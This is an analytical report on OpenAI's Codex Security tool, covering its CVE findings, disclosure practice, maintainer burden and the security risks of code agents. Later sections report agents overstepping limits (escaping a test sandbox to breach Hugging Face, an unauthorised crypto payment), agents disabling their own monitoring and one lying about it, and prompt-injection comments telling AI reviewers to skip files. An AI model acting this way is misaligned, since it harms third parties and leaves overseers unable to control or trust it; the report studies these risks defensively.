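OpenAI's launch announcement ended with a list of sixteen CVE identifiers for vulnerabilities that Codex Security had found in five open-source projects. Outsiders can check this list more easily than OpenAI's other evidence because the affected projects published their own advisories. Two of the projects, OpenSSL and GnuTLS, are encryption libraries. GnuPG encrypts and signs emails and files. Gogs lets a company run its own code-hosting site, much like a private GitHub. Thorium is a system for analysing malicious software, made by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

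| Project | Flaw | Identifier | Severity | Fix or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS | Reads past the end of a block of memory | CVE-2025-32989 | Medium | 8 July 2025 |
| GnuTLS | Frees the same memory twice | CVE-2025-32988 | Low | 8 July 2025 |
| GnuTLS | Writes one byte too far | CVE-2025-32990 | Low | 8 July 2025 |
| Thorium | Seven flaws, including weak checks on files, sessions and connections | CVE-2025-35430 to 35436 | Medium (all seven) | 20 August to 16 September 2025 |
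| Gogs | Lets an attacker bypass two-factor login | CVE-2025-64175 | High | 6 February 2026 |
| Gogs | Accepts uploads from people who haven't signed in | CVE-2026-25242 | Moderate | 17 February 2026 |
| GnuPG | Overflows memory when decrypting a crafted message | CVE-2026-24881 | High | 27 January 2026 |
| GnuPG | Overflows memory when using keys held in a security chip | CVE-2026-24882 | Not rated in the release notice | 27 January 2026 |
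| OpenSSL | Overflows memory when reading a crafted message | CVE-2025-15467 | High | 27 January 2026 |
| OpenSSL | Fails to check values in a key file | CVE-2025-11187 | Moderate | 27 January 2026 |

The GnuTLS ratings come from *gnutls 3.8.10* (Ueno, 2025), the announcement of the release that fixed all three flaws. CISA (2025) scored the Thorium flaws on a ten-point scale, none above 5.4. The main GnuPG flaw is more serious. *GnuPG security release* (James, 2026) relays the project's warning that attackers could very likely use it to run their own code remotely. The flaw scores 8.1 in *CVE-2026-24881* (2026), a database entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

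OpenAI wrote that it had reported "critical vulnerabilities" to widely used projects, but none of the flaws in the table is rated critical. Of the sixteen, three are rated high, ten medium or moderate, and two low, and one has no rating. The closest to critical is the Gogs upload flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25242* (2026) lists as a critical 9.8 under an older version of the scoring system and a medium 6.9 under the newer one. OpenAI may have meant flaws for which it listed no identifier.

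OpenAI and CISA also describe one vulnerability, CVE-2025-35430, differently. OpenAI lists it as a flaw that lets attackers write files to locations they choose, while CISA's summary mentions reading files. CISA scored it as having some impact on data integrity and none on confidentiality, which fits OpenAI's description better.

### A memory error in GnuTLS

A double-free is a bug in which a program frees, or gives back, the same block of memory twice. The second free may release memory that another part of the program has started using, or damage the records that track which memory is free.

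The double-free in GnuTLS involved certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. A certificate can list several names for its owner, and an entry called otherName holds names that don't fit the usual types, such as web and email addresses. Each of these entries includes a numeric code for the type of name. GitHub's *ghsa-fv5h-vqpf-6fqj* (2025) describes what could happen when GnuTLS exported an entry with an invalid code:

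1. One function passed a data structure to a second function, which was supposed to fill in the entry.
2. The second function met the invalid code, stopped with an error and deleted the structure.
3. The first function, which still owned the structure, later tried to delete it too.

Each deletion looks like sensible cleanup. Spotting the mistake requires knowing which function owns the structure. The mistake only takes effect when the code is invalid, which rarely happens in ordinary use. It could then cause a crash or corrupt memory, depending on how the system manages memory.

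In a public letter to GnuTLS, *[Security] Vulnerability in GnuTLS otherName SAN export*, OpenAI's researchers rated the risk as medium, attached a report and offered to help check a patch. They promised to publish only by agreement or if they judged that the risk required it. GnuTLS later rated the flaw as low, so OpenAI's rating was slightly high.

### A logic error in Gogs

With two-factor login, a user enters a password and then a second proof of identity, usually a temporary code from a phone. Services also issue single-use recovery codes for people who lose their phones, and each code should work only for the person who received it.

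Gogs did not enforce this. According to GitHub's *Gogs Vulnerable to 2FA Bypass via Recovery Code* (2026), the function that checked a recovery code ignored the user's ID it was given and searched the database for any matching unused code, whoever owned it. Someone with a stolen password could therefore get past the second step with a code from a different account, even though two-factor login is meant to protect people whose passwords have leaked.

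The mistake had been in Gogs since April 2017, when a programmer added two-factor login. It is much like the missing ownership check in the invoice example. The database search was correctly written and contained no dangerous operation, so a scanner that looks for hostile input reaching a risky command would have nothing to flag. To spot the mistake, a reviewer has to know that each recovery code belongs to a particular user. OpenAI dated the discovery to August 2025 and credited GPT-5.

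### The count and the credits

OpenAI's announcement gives a total of fourteen CVEs, "with dual reporting on two", but lists sixteen identifiers and describes them as "some examples".

OpenAI most likely counted fourteen flaws as its own and left out two that somebody else had also reported. Its October 2025 announcement of Aardvark supports this, because it counted ten CVEs, which matches the three in GnuTLS and the seven in Thorium. The flaws in Gogs and GnuPG bring the total to fourteen, leaving only the two in OpenSSL.

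OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits both OpenSSL flaws to researchers at Aisle, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. It also credits one of them to Hamza, a researcher from Metadust. Neither entry mentions OpenAI. Aisle's Stanislav Fort reported the more serious flaw on 14 December 2025, according to OpenSSL's *Stack buffer overflow in CMS (Auth)EnvelopedData parsing (CVE-2025-15467)*. ITOps Times quotes a statement that all twelve issues repaired in that release were "disclosed to us by AISLE". OpenAI may well have found the two flaws independently, but it didn't publish the dates of its reports.

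Ueno credits the one-byte error in GnuTLS to David Aitel without mentioning OpenAI, but OpenAI lists Dave Aitel as a contributor to Aardvark. The credit for the medium-severity GnuTLS flaw reads "Spotted by oss-fuzz and reported by OpenAI Security Research Team". OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes open-source projects, so a conventional tool had also detected this flaw.

Public credits therefore support OpenAI's involvement in thirteen of the sixteen cases, if the credit to Aitel counts. The exceptions are the two OpenSSL flaws and the second GnuPG flaw, for which the release notice names no discoverer.

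OpenAI also said it had reported vulnerabilities to OpenSSH, libssh, PHP and Chromium, but the list contains no CVE for any of them. These would be more impressive examples than Gogs or Thorium, because administrators all over the world use OpenSSH to log in to servers and Chromium is the basis of the Chrome browser. Readers can't check OpenAI's claim from the list, but the missing CVEs don't show that it was wrong, since a project can repair a flaw without requesting a CVE and some reports may still have been private in March.

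The thirteen credited findings are good evidence that OpenAI's system could find real flaws in open-source projects, including one that people had overlooked for eight years. They are weaker evidence of what customers get from the product. Red Hat, which distributes GnuTLS with its own software, opened its entry for the double-free in April 2025, eleven months before Codex Security had that name. OpenAI's engineers also reviewed the reports before sending them. The announcement omits the number of projects scanned and the number of suspected flaws the engineers rejected.

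### Why maintainers complain about reports

Maintainers complained to OpenAI about poor reports, which are hardest on small teams. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of those studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week for a project and receives twelve security reports, each of which takes half an hour to check. Checking them all would take six hours. If eleven are false, the volunteer may not reach the real one that week, and will have no time left to repair it.

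cURL, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, cancelled its bug bounty, as *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* notes in its title. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report real vulnerabilities. This works well when a report takes days of skilled work. When a language model can write a plausible report in a minute, a bounty also gives people a reason to send dozens and hope that one earns money. The sender risks almost nothing, while the maintainers have to read them all.

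The bots that Sandi Besen described on IBM's podcast cause a related problem by posting unverified bug reports in public. False reports waste the maintainers' time, and correct ones can be worse because they reveal flaws publicly before the project has a fix.

AI can also produce good reports. Aisle used an AI system to find the flaws it reported, and the statement in ITOps Times praises the quality of its reports. So the complaint is mainly about unchecked reports, whether a person or a program sends them.

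Trail of Bits divides the maintainers' problem into duplicates, false positives and exaggerated severity. It considers duplicates the easiest to handle, since even simple AI tools can compare a new report with the existing ones. False positives and severity are harder because they depend on the project. The firm found that, without guidance, models tend to rate everything as critical.

It advises maintainers to write down what their project considers a vulnerability and to tell AI agents where to find that text, for example in a file called AGENTS.md. The security documentation of pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. This supports OpenAI's decision to start each Codex Security scan from an editable threat model. Maintainers have to write this document first, but it can improve reports from everyone who uses it.

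### OpenAI's disclosure policy

OpenAI's answer in March was to send fewer reports with better evidence. It had already set out rules for this in OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). If an automated system finds a flaw, a security engineer must review the report before it leaves the company. If an engineer finds it, a second engineer must do so. Reports normally include:

- a summary of the possible harm
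- the affected versions
- steps for reproducing the flaw, or a proof of concept, where possible
- a ready-made environment for the test, where feasible

OpenAI prefers to send these reports to a project's security address or through GitHub's private reporting system. It avoids public issue lists and generally doesn't take part in bug bounties. For OpenAI's own reports, this addresses both problems Besen described with the bots. The policy doesn't cover customers who run Codex Security on somebody else's project and send the results without reading them.

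Many security researchers give a project a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. OpenAI does not commit to one. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair. OpenAI can still publish if the project agrees, if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the maintainers don't respond or fail to act with reasonable care. It also reserves the right to publish for other reasons, including the public interest.

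An open-ended schedule suits volunteers, who may not be able to stop other work when twenty reports arrive together. A deadline protects users, who can't defend themselves against a flaw they don't know about and may wait a long time for a repair if nobody is pressing for one. For example, OpenAI reported the Gogs bypass on 6 August 2025, and the public advisory appeared on 6 February 2026. A 90-day deadline would have expired in early November. Publication then might have sped up the repair, or it might have given attackers three months with an unprotected target.

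OpenAI's approach looks reasonable for a company that may report many flaws to the same small team. It would be easier to defend if OpenAI regularly published how many reports are still open and how old the oldest is. That would put some pressure on slow projects without revealing any flaw.

### Codex for OSS

OpenAI also gives selected maintainers free ChatGPT Pro and Plus accounts, code review and Codex Security through a program called Codex for OSS (open-source software). It had begun admitting the first group by the March launch. OpenAI said vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, had already used Codex Security to find and patch issues as part of its normal work.

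Maintainers who run the scan themselves have some advantages over those who receive a stranger's report. They see the findings first and in private, can correct the threat model, and can run the scan when they have time. But they have to sort the findings themselves. A project with one overworked volunteer may gain little from a free tool that produces another list of findings, even one that is better than most.

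### How Patch the Planet works

OpenAI founded Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits and launched it on 22 June 2026. The programme provides people as well as software. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, and the security firm Calif help sort reports, disclose vulnerabilities and search for more. Digital Trends reported that a fifth of Trail of Bits' staff worked on the opening sprint. It also reported that OpenAI was subsidising about 20 trillion tokens of Codex Security use, for both private and open-source code.

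As OpenAI describes it, the engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want, which might be checking reports, writing patches or improving the project's automated tests. They then search for flaws with OpenAI's models. Before a finding reaches a maintainer, an engineer must:

1. reproduce the evidence
2. compare the finding with the project's documentation and threat model
3. remove duplicates
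4. reassess the severity
5. decide which confirmed flaws to repair first

The engineers also write and test patches in the form the project prefers. The maintainers still decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws. Participating projects receive ChatGPT Pro, credits for OpenAI's API and, under certain conditions, Codex Security.

This moves most of the sorting from unpaid maintainers to paid specialists. If the engineers examine 100 suspected flaws and 20 are real, the maintainers read 20 reports instead of 100. But specialists' time is much scarcer than tokens, so the method may be hard to extend from 30 projects to the thousands of others that people depend on.

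### Results of the first sprint

The first sprint lasted five days and covered 19 projects, including cURL, the Go programming language, the Python package index PyPI and the encryption collection RustCrypto. Trail of Bits reported hundreds of bugs, 64 public pull requests and 51 public issues. Projects had already merged 37 patches and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. The firm considers these figures too low, because several projects receive security reports through private channels.

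If all 37 patches were among the 64 public pull requests, maintainers had accepted 58% of the requests almost immediately. That is a good sign because maintainers can refuse patches that are wrong or badly written. But the pull requests also included new features for RustCrypto, a clearer confirmation message for PyPI's administrators and an automatic security check for python.org, so the sprint did not necessarily repair 37 vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not have been bug or security fixes.

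The engineers described several ways of searching that worked well:

- To find variants of old flaws, they built a system that takes past CVEs, extracts the underlying mistake and searches other code for something similar. Separate agents then reject false positives and duplicates before an engineer looks.
- To compare programs that should behave alike, they had Codex write the code that connects different implementations of the same standard. Differences between them led to an issue in pyca/cryptography and several in software that handles certificates.
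- For zlib, a widely used compression library, GPT-5.5-Cyber built a complete set of fuzzing tests in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that an expert would have needed two to three weeks.

The engineers asked the model to find flaws that attackers could exploit remotely, and it used fuzzing without being told to. In *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2 July 2026), Trail of Bits wrote that the programme's longer-term aim was to reduce the burden on maintainers. By then it was working with more than 30 projects.

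OpenAI reported larger discoveries in operating systems and browsers on the day it launched the programme. Its researchers confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD and found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of possible issues in the Linux kernel and produced 24 working demonstrations of how an ordinary user could gain greater privileges. OpenAI didn't say how many of the Linux flaws developers had fixed. Most of this work also used OpenAI's models outside Codex Security, so the results are better evidence of what the models and engineers can do than of what Codex Security can do.

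### Whether fixing is now the bottleneck

OpenAI argued in June that the bottleneck in security had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Under the heading "Finding the bugs is now the easy part", Trail of Bits made the broader claim that the hard parts now include confirming a flaw, judging its severity and coordinating disclosure. Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* reports a similar claim from Aisle, that humans are the limiting factor. All three companies sell services that would be more valuable if these claims were true.

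Scanners still miss many flaws. In the university test on 265 code changes, the Codex Security plugin missed more than half of the known vulnerabilities. AISLE also advertises that it found six CVEs in cURL after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. But repairs can be a project's bottleneck even if many of its flaws remain undiscovered. If a team receives ten real reports a week and can deal with four, its backlog grows by six a week, and a better scanner would make it grow faster.

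The advisories provide a few measurements of how long repairs take.

| Flaw | Date of report | Public fix or advisory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS double-free | By 15 April 2025 | 8 July 2025 | At least 12 weeks |
| Gogs two-factor bypass | 6 August 2025 | 6 February 2026 | 26 weeks |
| Gogs upload flaw | 6 August 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 28 weeks |
| OpenSSL message overflow | 14 December 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 6 weeks |
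| GnuPG message overflow | 18 January 2026 | 27 January 2026 | 9 days |

The GnuTLS date is from Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32988 gnutls* (2025), and the Gogs upload flaw's date is from GitHub's *Unauthenticated File Upload in Gogs* (2026). The OpenSSL row starts with Aisle's report. During the Patch the Planet sprint, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving a private report, faster than any project in the table.

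The long delays probably had little to do with writing code. Fixing the Gogs bypass mainly required a small change to make the database search include the user's ID, yet users waited six months for the advisory. Somebody also had to read the report, test the change and prepare a release, and an AI-written patch shortens only part of that process. The aiohttp case suggests that a team with clear reports and available people can move very quickly without an AI-written patch.

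The OpenSSL credits also show that outsiders can write a substantial part of the fixes, though the maintainers still have to review and release every one. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* reports that half of Aisle's findings shipped with fixes the company had written. For the twelve flaws of January 2026, OpenSSL lists Aisle's researchers as authors or co-authors of five fixes. Other developers wrote the remaining seven, including those for the two flaws on OpenAI's list.

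OpenAI is probably right that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the main constraint for projects that receive many good reports. But its term for the new constraint, "patching", is too narrow, because these projects seem to be short of attention from people who know the code and the project. For projects that receive mostly bad reports, the main constraint is an earlier step, sorting the reports.

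OpenAI and Trail of Bits could settle this by publishing, for each finding, the dates when it was reported and confirmed, and when its patch was proposed, merged and released. Suppose the typical flaw took two days to confirm and one to patch, then waited 40 days for review and 20 for release. Automatic patching would save at most one day out of 63, and money for reviewers would help far more. If confirmation took 40 days and review took two, better validation would be the priority.

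Counts of merged patches would be more useful if they separated security fixes from other improvements and came with counts of the patches that maintainers rejected or rewrote and those that later caused new problems. Patch the Planet has a waiting list, so researchers could fairly compare the backlog and time to fix in projects that have joined with those in similar projects still waiting. They should also record how many hours maintainers spend on security, since a programme could shorten the time to fix while leaving volunteers with more work.

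## The risk of giving a security agent access to code

On IBM's podcast, Kaoutar El Maghraoui described a "permission dilemma". To work well, Codex Security has to read a company's code, run it in a sandbox and eventually be able to change it. An attacker who took control of the agent would gain the same access. El Maghraoui said the agent had "the key to the kingdom", and asked whether companies were concentrating too much power in it.

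Tim Hwang added that a company would have to trust OpenAI a lot to use the product on a large scale. Sandi Besen replied that people already trust all their providers automatically. She was partly right, since customers of the hosted service already keep their code on GitHub. But GitHub mainly stores the code, while Codex Security also writes down how to attack it.

The agent's power to change code is narrower than El Maghraoui feared. It only proposes patches, so a compromised agent would still have to get a harmful patch past a human reviewer. But reading and running the code also carry risks. The code or the findings could leak, a hostile file could mislead the agent, or an attacker could exploit a flaw in Codex itself. Even without an attacker, the agent could do something nobody asked for.

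### Hosted and local scans

These risks depend partly on where the scan runs. The hosted service works on OpenAI's servers, while the plugin runs scans and stores findings on the user's machine, according to OpenAI. *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* notes that the CLI uses OpenAI's hosted models by default, so even a local scan sends the code that the agent reads to OpenAI. If the user chooses another company's hosted model, the code goes to that company.

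OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the default protections for Codex as a whole. The hosted service runs through Codex Cloud, so it presumably has the cloud defaults.

| | Hosted service | Plugin and CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | A container that OpenAI manages | The user's computer or a build server |
| Internet access for commands | On during setup, then off by default | Off by default |
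| Passwords and keys | Codex Cloud removes configured secrets before the agent starts | Depends on what the machine holds |
| Administrators' controls | Enterprise and Edu workspaces can limit access by role | Companies can impose settings that users can't override |
| Where findings are | OpenAI's website | The user's machine |

Users can weaken several of these protections. A customer can turn on internet access for a cloud environment, and a local user can choose a mode with no sandbox and no approval requests, which OpenAI advises against.

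Scanning code on a local machine and scanning it on OpenAI's servers carry different risks. If the invoice company scans an unfamiliar library on a programmer's laptop, the findings stay on the laptop, but the library might be able to reach the password for the live database if it is stored there. Using a container on OpenAI's servers keeps the library away from that password but gives OpenAI the findings.

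### Private code and lists of unfixed flaws

An attacker who steals a company's code still has to search it for flaws. If they also steal the agent's findings, much of that work is already done. A finding stops being useful to the attacker once the company fixes the live software, so a leak does more damage when the company has a long backlog of confirmed, unfixed flaws.

Role-based permissions reduce the number of accounts that could expose this list. Administrators can link them to groups in the company's staff directory, so access changes when people move between teams. OpenAI also advises companies that don't yet use GitHub's cloud service to try Codex Security on lower-risk or non-production code first.

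Automated builds need extra care because they often save result files where many employees can open them. In its guide to reviewing code changes, OpenAI tells teams to keep these files private and to check the content, the audience and any required approvals before publishing a finding.

The hosted service's copy of the repository is temporary, but customers also need to know what happens to the findings and the record of the agent's work. In a forum post titled *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, a user asked whether people could permanently delete old sessions, noting that they can contain error logs and details of private software. The post doesn't prove that deletion is impossible, but a company should find out before connecting sensitive code.

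Customers also depend on OpenAI's suppliers. In a supply-chain attack, somebody tampers with software that other companies install. In May 2026, such an attack on TanStack, an open-source library, caused a security issue at OpenAI. NTD's *OpenAI Says No User Data Breached After Security Issue With Open-Source Library* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that anyone accessed user data.

### Hostile instructions in a repository

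A repository contains a lot of ordinary text, including comments, commit messages and documentation. A language model reads this text along with the user's request and may mistake a sentence in a file for an instruction, which is called prompt injection. For example, a contributor could add a comment to tell AI reviewers that a certain folder needs no inspection.

The agent might then skip the folder and miss a flaw, or a different instruction might lead it to send private data to a stranger. A sandbox without internet access can block the data leak but can't keep the agent from missing the flaw. Liu and Gao's experiments with false assurances suggest that missed flaws are a serious concern, although those assurances came from a supposed analysis tool and not from instructions hidden in the code.

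OpenAI warns that prompt injection can make Codex fetch and follow untrusted instructions. By default, Codex searches a stored index of web pages instead of opening live ones, which gives attackers fewer chances to show it a malicious page. OpenAI still tells users to treat search results as untrusted.

OpenAI's sample configurations for automated builds give the API key only to the scanning step and skip pull requests from forks, which are copies of a repository that outsiders may control. These limits protect the key, but an open-source project may receive most of its outside contributions from forks. Its maintainers would need to scan those contributions another way, such as on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable.

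The GitHub example also shows the difference between an instruction and a technical limit. The agent can write to its working folder because it needs to create temporary files, and only an instruction in the prompt keeps it from changing the source code. But the job's permission for the repository on GitHub is read-only, so the agent couldn't use it to upload a changed file even if it ignored the prompt.

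### Flaws in Codex itself

An agent is also software, and attackers can exploit flaws in it even if the model behaves perfectly. BeyondTrust, a company that secures accounts and access, found such a flaw in Codex and reported it to OpenAI in December 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Codex handled GitHub branch names unsafely, which could have let an attacker run commands in the agent's container and steal the token Codex used to sign in to GitHub.

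SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that the tokens were short-lived, which would have given a thief less time to use one. But a stolen token is still dangerous because the agent's rules don't restrict the thief. Codex Security is supposed to propose patches for review, but a thief could skip that step and use the token directly, within whatever permissions it had.

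OpenAI fixed the flaw. TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'* lists stronger checks on input, safer handling of commands and tighter controls on tokens among the changes. These reports are about the general Codex agent and do not mention Codex Security. But the hosted version of Codex Security reaches repositories through Codex Cloud, so its customers also depend on that platform's security.

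In August 2026, the Chinese security company 360 announced six more flaws in Codex. TechWeb's *360最新发现OpenAI Codex 6个高价值安全漏洞* (2026) reports that just opening an untrusted project folder could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. 360 said it had reported the flaws to the Chinese authorities. The article doesn't mention a fix or link the flaws to Codex Security, but 360 remarked that OpenAI's own products still have blind spots even though the company sells a code-review tool.

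If 360 is right, the flaws matter especially for local security work, because people often open a project to find out whether it is safe. They could reduce the danger by opening unfamiliar code on a separate machine with no passwords or customer data.

### Agents that exceed their task

Some models try to get around missing permissions. Suppose the invoice website won't start in the sandbox because it needs a database password. The agent should report that it couldn't run the test, but an overly persistent one might look for a password elsewhere and connect to the company's live database.

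*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026. Most took place in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment in June from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally the same month.

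The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The models left their isolated test environment, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data while looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

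The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

The incident took place in an internal test of the models, so Codex Security was not involved. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also the default model for the Codex Security CLI that month. OpenAI says the tests lacked the safeguards, system prompts and automatic reviews it uses in its products, and argues that its production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, but it means customers rely on those safeguards, as well as on the model itself, to prevent unsafe actions.

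OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies persistence as one cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that did an unusually large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible, and some took greater risks as they continued.

Security scans can create similar conditions. The CLI uses extra-high reasoning by default, and the agent can't reproduce every flaw it suspects. But the plugin's instructions allow the agent to stop safely by reporting which proof is missing. A customer should also give the agent access only to what it needs for the test.

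After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model, restricted internet access, began building more isolated sandboxes and expanded its monitoring of the models' reasoning. It later reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The company cautions that models may recognise when they are being tested, so the improvement in ordinary use could differ.

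Two cases from October were closer to Codex Security's everyday work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing software, after misreading an earlier instruction not to send messages. A second agent removed a monitoring connection while moving a program to a new system, then falsely told the user it hadn't. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

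Neither account mentions Codex Security, but a security patch could contain the same kind of mistake. Reviewers would have a good chance of noticing it if they read every changed line, but would miss it if they read only the agent's summary.

### A second agent as supervisor

El Maghraoui suggested "another guardrail agent" whose only job would be to check that the security agent had not been compromised. Besen said that supervising agents were already common. Hwang imagined Codex Security evaluating Codex Security.

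Codex has a feature much like this, called Auto-review. When Codex wants to do something that requires approval, such as leaving the sandbox, a reviewer agent can decide in place of the user. It looks for attempts to steal data, search for passwords, weaken security or destroy files. It refuses the most dangerous actions, and if it fails or runs out of time, the action does not go ahead. Users have to turn the feature on. In August, OpenAI urged Daybreak customers who gave Codex full access to switch to Auto-review.

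Auto-review doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't detect if a hostile comment had caused the agent to skip a folder.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes another safeguard, a monitor that examines an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works and can stop the conversation. The agent doesn't wait for the monitor to finish its check, so it could complete a harmful action before being stopped. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and still recommends human approval for important actions.

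OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes a further check that the company uses internally. When a security alert involves Codex, an AI agent reads the logs and gives its analysis to the security team. The logs can show the user's request, the approvals and the results of each action, which is useful when an agent gives a false account of its work, as in the October case. Enterprise and Edu customers can get Codex activity logs through OpenAI's compliance platform, but the separate log export for local use is off by default.

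The October cases also show how a supervisor can fail. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that neither task stopped automatically and that OpenAI then revised one of its review checks. A researcher warned that monitoring is unreliable if the agent can disable it. The supervising model can also make mistakes. In the hospital data case, Forlini reports, an automatic grader did not consistently flag the behaviour, and in October another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

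A supervisor is therefore most useful alongside limits that neither agent can change. If the container has no internet connection, nobody has to rely on the supervisor to notice that the other agent is about to send out private code.

Besen complained that outsiders couldn't see how companies governed these systems. That complaint now applies mainly to the hosted service, because OpenAI has published the plugin's instructions and Auto-review's default policy, which is in the public Codex repository. Large customers can replace part of that policy with their own rules.

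### What to find out before granting access

Some of what an organisation needs to know is in OpenAI's public documentation, but other answers depend on its contract and settings.

| Question | What is public | What the organisation should check |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the code and findings go? | The basic difference between hosted and local scans | Which company runs the chosen model, and how long it keeps the data |
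| What can the agent reach? | Codex's default network and file limits | Whether anyone has changed the defaults, and which passwords are on the machine |
| Who can see unfixed flaws? | The role settings for Enterprise and Edu | Which employees and automated systems can open the results |
| Who approves risky actions? | The default Auto-review policy | Whether a person, a reviewer agent or nobody approves them |
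| How often do agents overstep? | Individual cases, and a comparison of two models on general Codex tasks | Figures for security scans with the model it plans to use |
| How soon would it hear about an incident? | The dates of several past cases | The notification deadline in its contract |

OpenAI also refers enterprises to a white paper on Codex security, which would be a sensible place to look for details about data handling.

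An organisation can test some of the protections itself. It could create a repository with invented data, plant a known flaw in one file, and add a comment telling AI reviewers to ignore that file. It could then scan the repository several times with the comment and several times without it, to allow for chance differences. If the agent missed the flaw only when the comment was present, the organisation would know that it could not rely on the scan to review code from strangers.

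## Whether such tools help defenders more than attackers

On IBM's podcast, Tim Hwang recalled that people had expected AI agents to make computer security a lot worse by helping people release insecure software and attackers find the flaws in it. He asked whether products like Codex Security eased this worry, and Kaoutar El Maghraoui thought they did. She called Codex Security "the birth of a defender's advantage" and compared it to an immune system that scans code faster than any human and repairs what it finds.

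When OpenAI announced Aardvark in October 2025, it described a similar aim of tipping the balance in favour of defenders. By August 2026, however, it expected attackers to use AI at unprecedented speed, sometimes with no person involved, and wrote that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare".

### The defenders' head start

The invoice company has several advantages over an attacker. It has the full source code, while an outsider sees only the website and has to guess how it works. It can scan the commit that adds the PDF button before any customer can use the button. It can also repair the flaw, which stops every attacker from using it.

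OpenAI's *Defense Factory* adds that defenders can use the newest models, while attackers rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. This gives defenders a lead only while open-weight models are less capable than the newest ones. OpenAI graphs this lead but labels the curves as illustrative, so the graph is not evidence of how long the lead will last.

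The Firefox browser is a good example of the optimistic case. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released on 5 November, to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, has shipped fixes for many of them, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). Attackers can no longer use the fixed flaws against anyone who has updated the browser. But unlike Mozilla, many software projects don't have paid security staff and can't send updates straight to users.

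### What attackers gain

Defenders lose the advantage of having the source code when that code is public. Attackers can scan an open-source library as easily as its maintainers can, and OpenAI cites an estimate that open source underpins 70–90% of modern software. The invoice company can keep its own code private, but attackers can still study many of the components it uses.

An attacker also needs only one usable flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws and its owner fixes 16. If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each of the other four, they have a 94% chance of finding at least one. The 50% figure is probably too high if both sides use similar models, because the four remaining flaws are ones that such models tend to miss. With a 10% chance for each, the attacker would still find at least one about a third of the time.

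Slow patching helps attackers too. When a project publishes a repair, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. People who haven't installed the update remain exposed to a flaw that is now public. AI can help attackers turn this information into a working attack faster. Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. Of these, 588 were previously unknown, so about 360 were already known. Each attack could give somebody with an ordinary account full control of the machine.

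However, a flaw doesn't always lead to a serious breach. In CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, Doug Merritt, who runs the cloud security company Aviatrix, argues that the damage depends on how far an intruder can move before anyone notices. If the invoice website can reach only the invoice database, an attacker who breaks into it can't go on to the payroll system. Merritt's company sells this kind of protection, but his argument is sound, and OpenAI's own tests provide some evidence for it. Riley reports that neither GPT-6 Cyber nor the general model GPT-6 Astra got past fully hardened targets.

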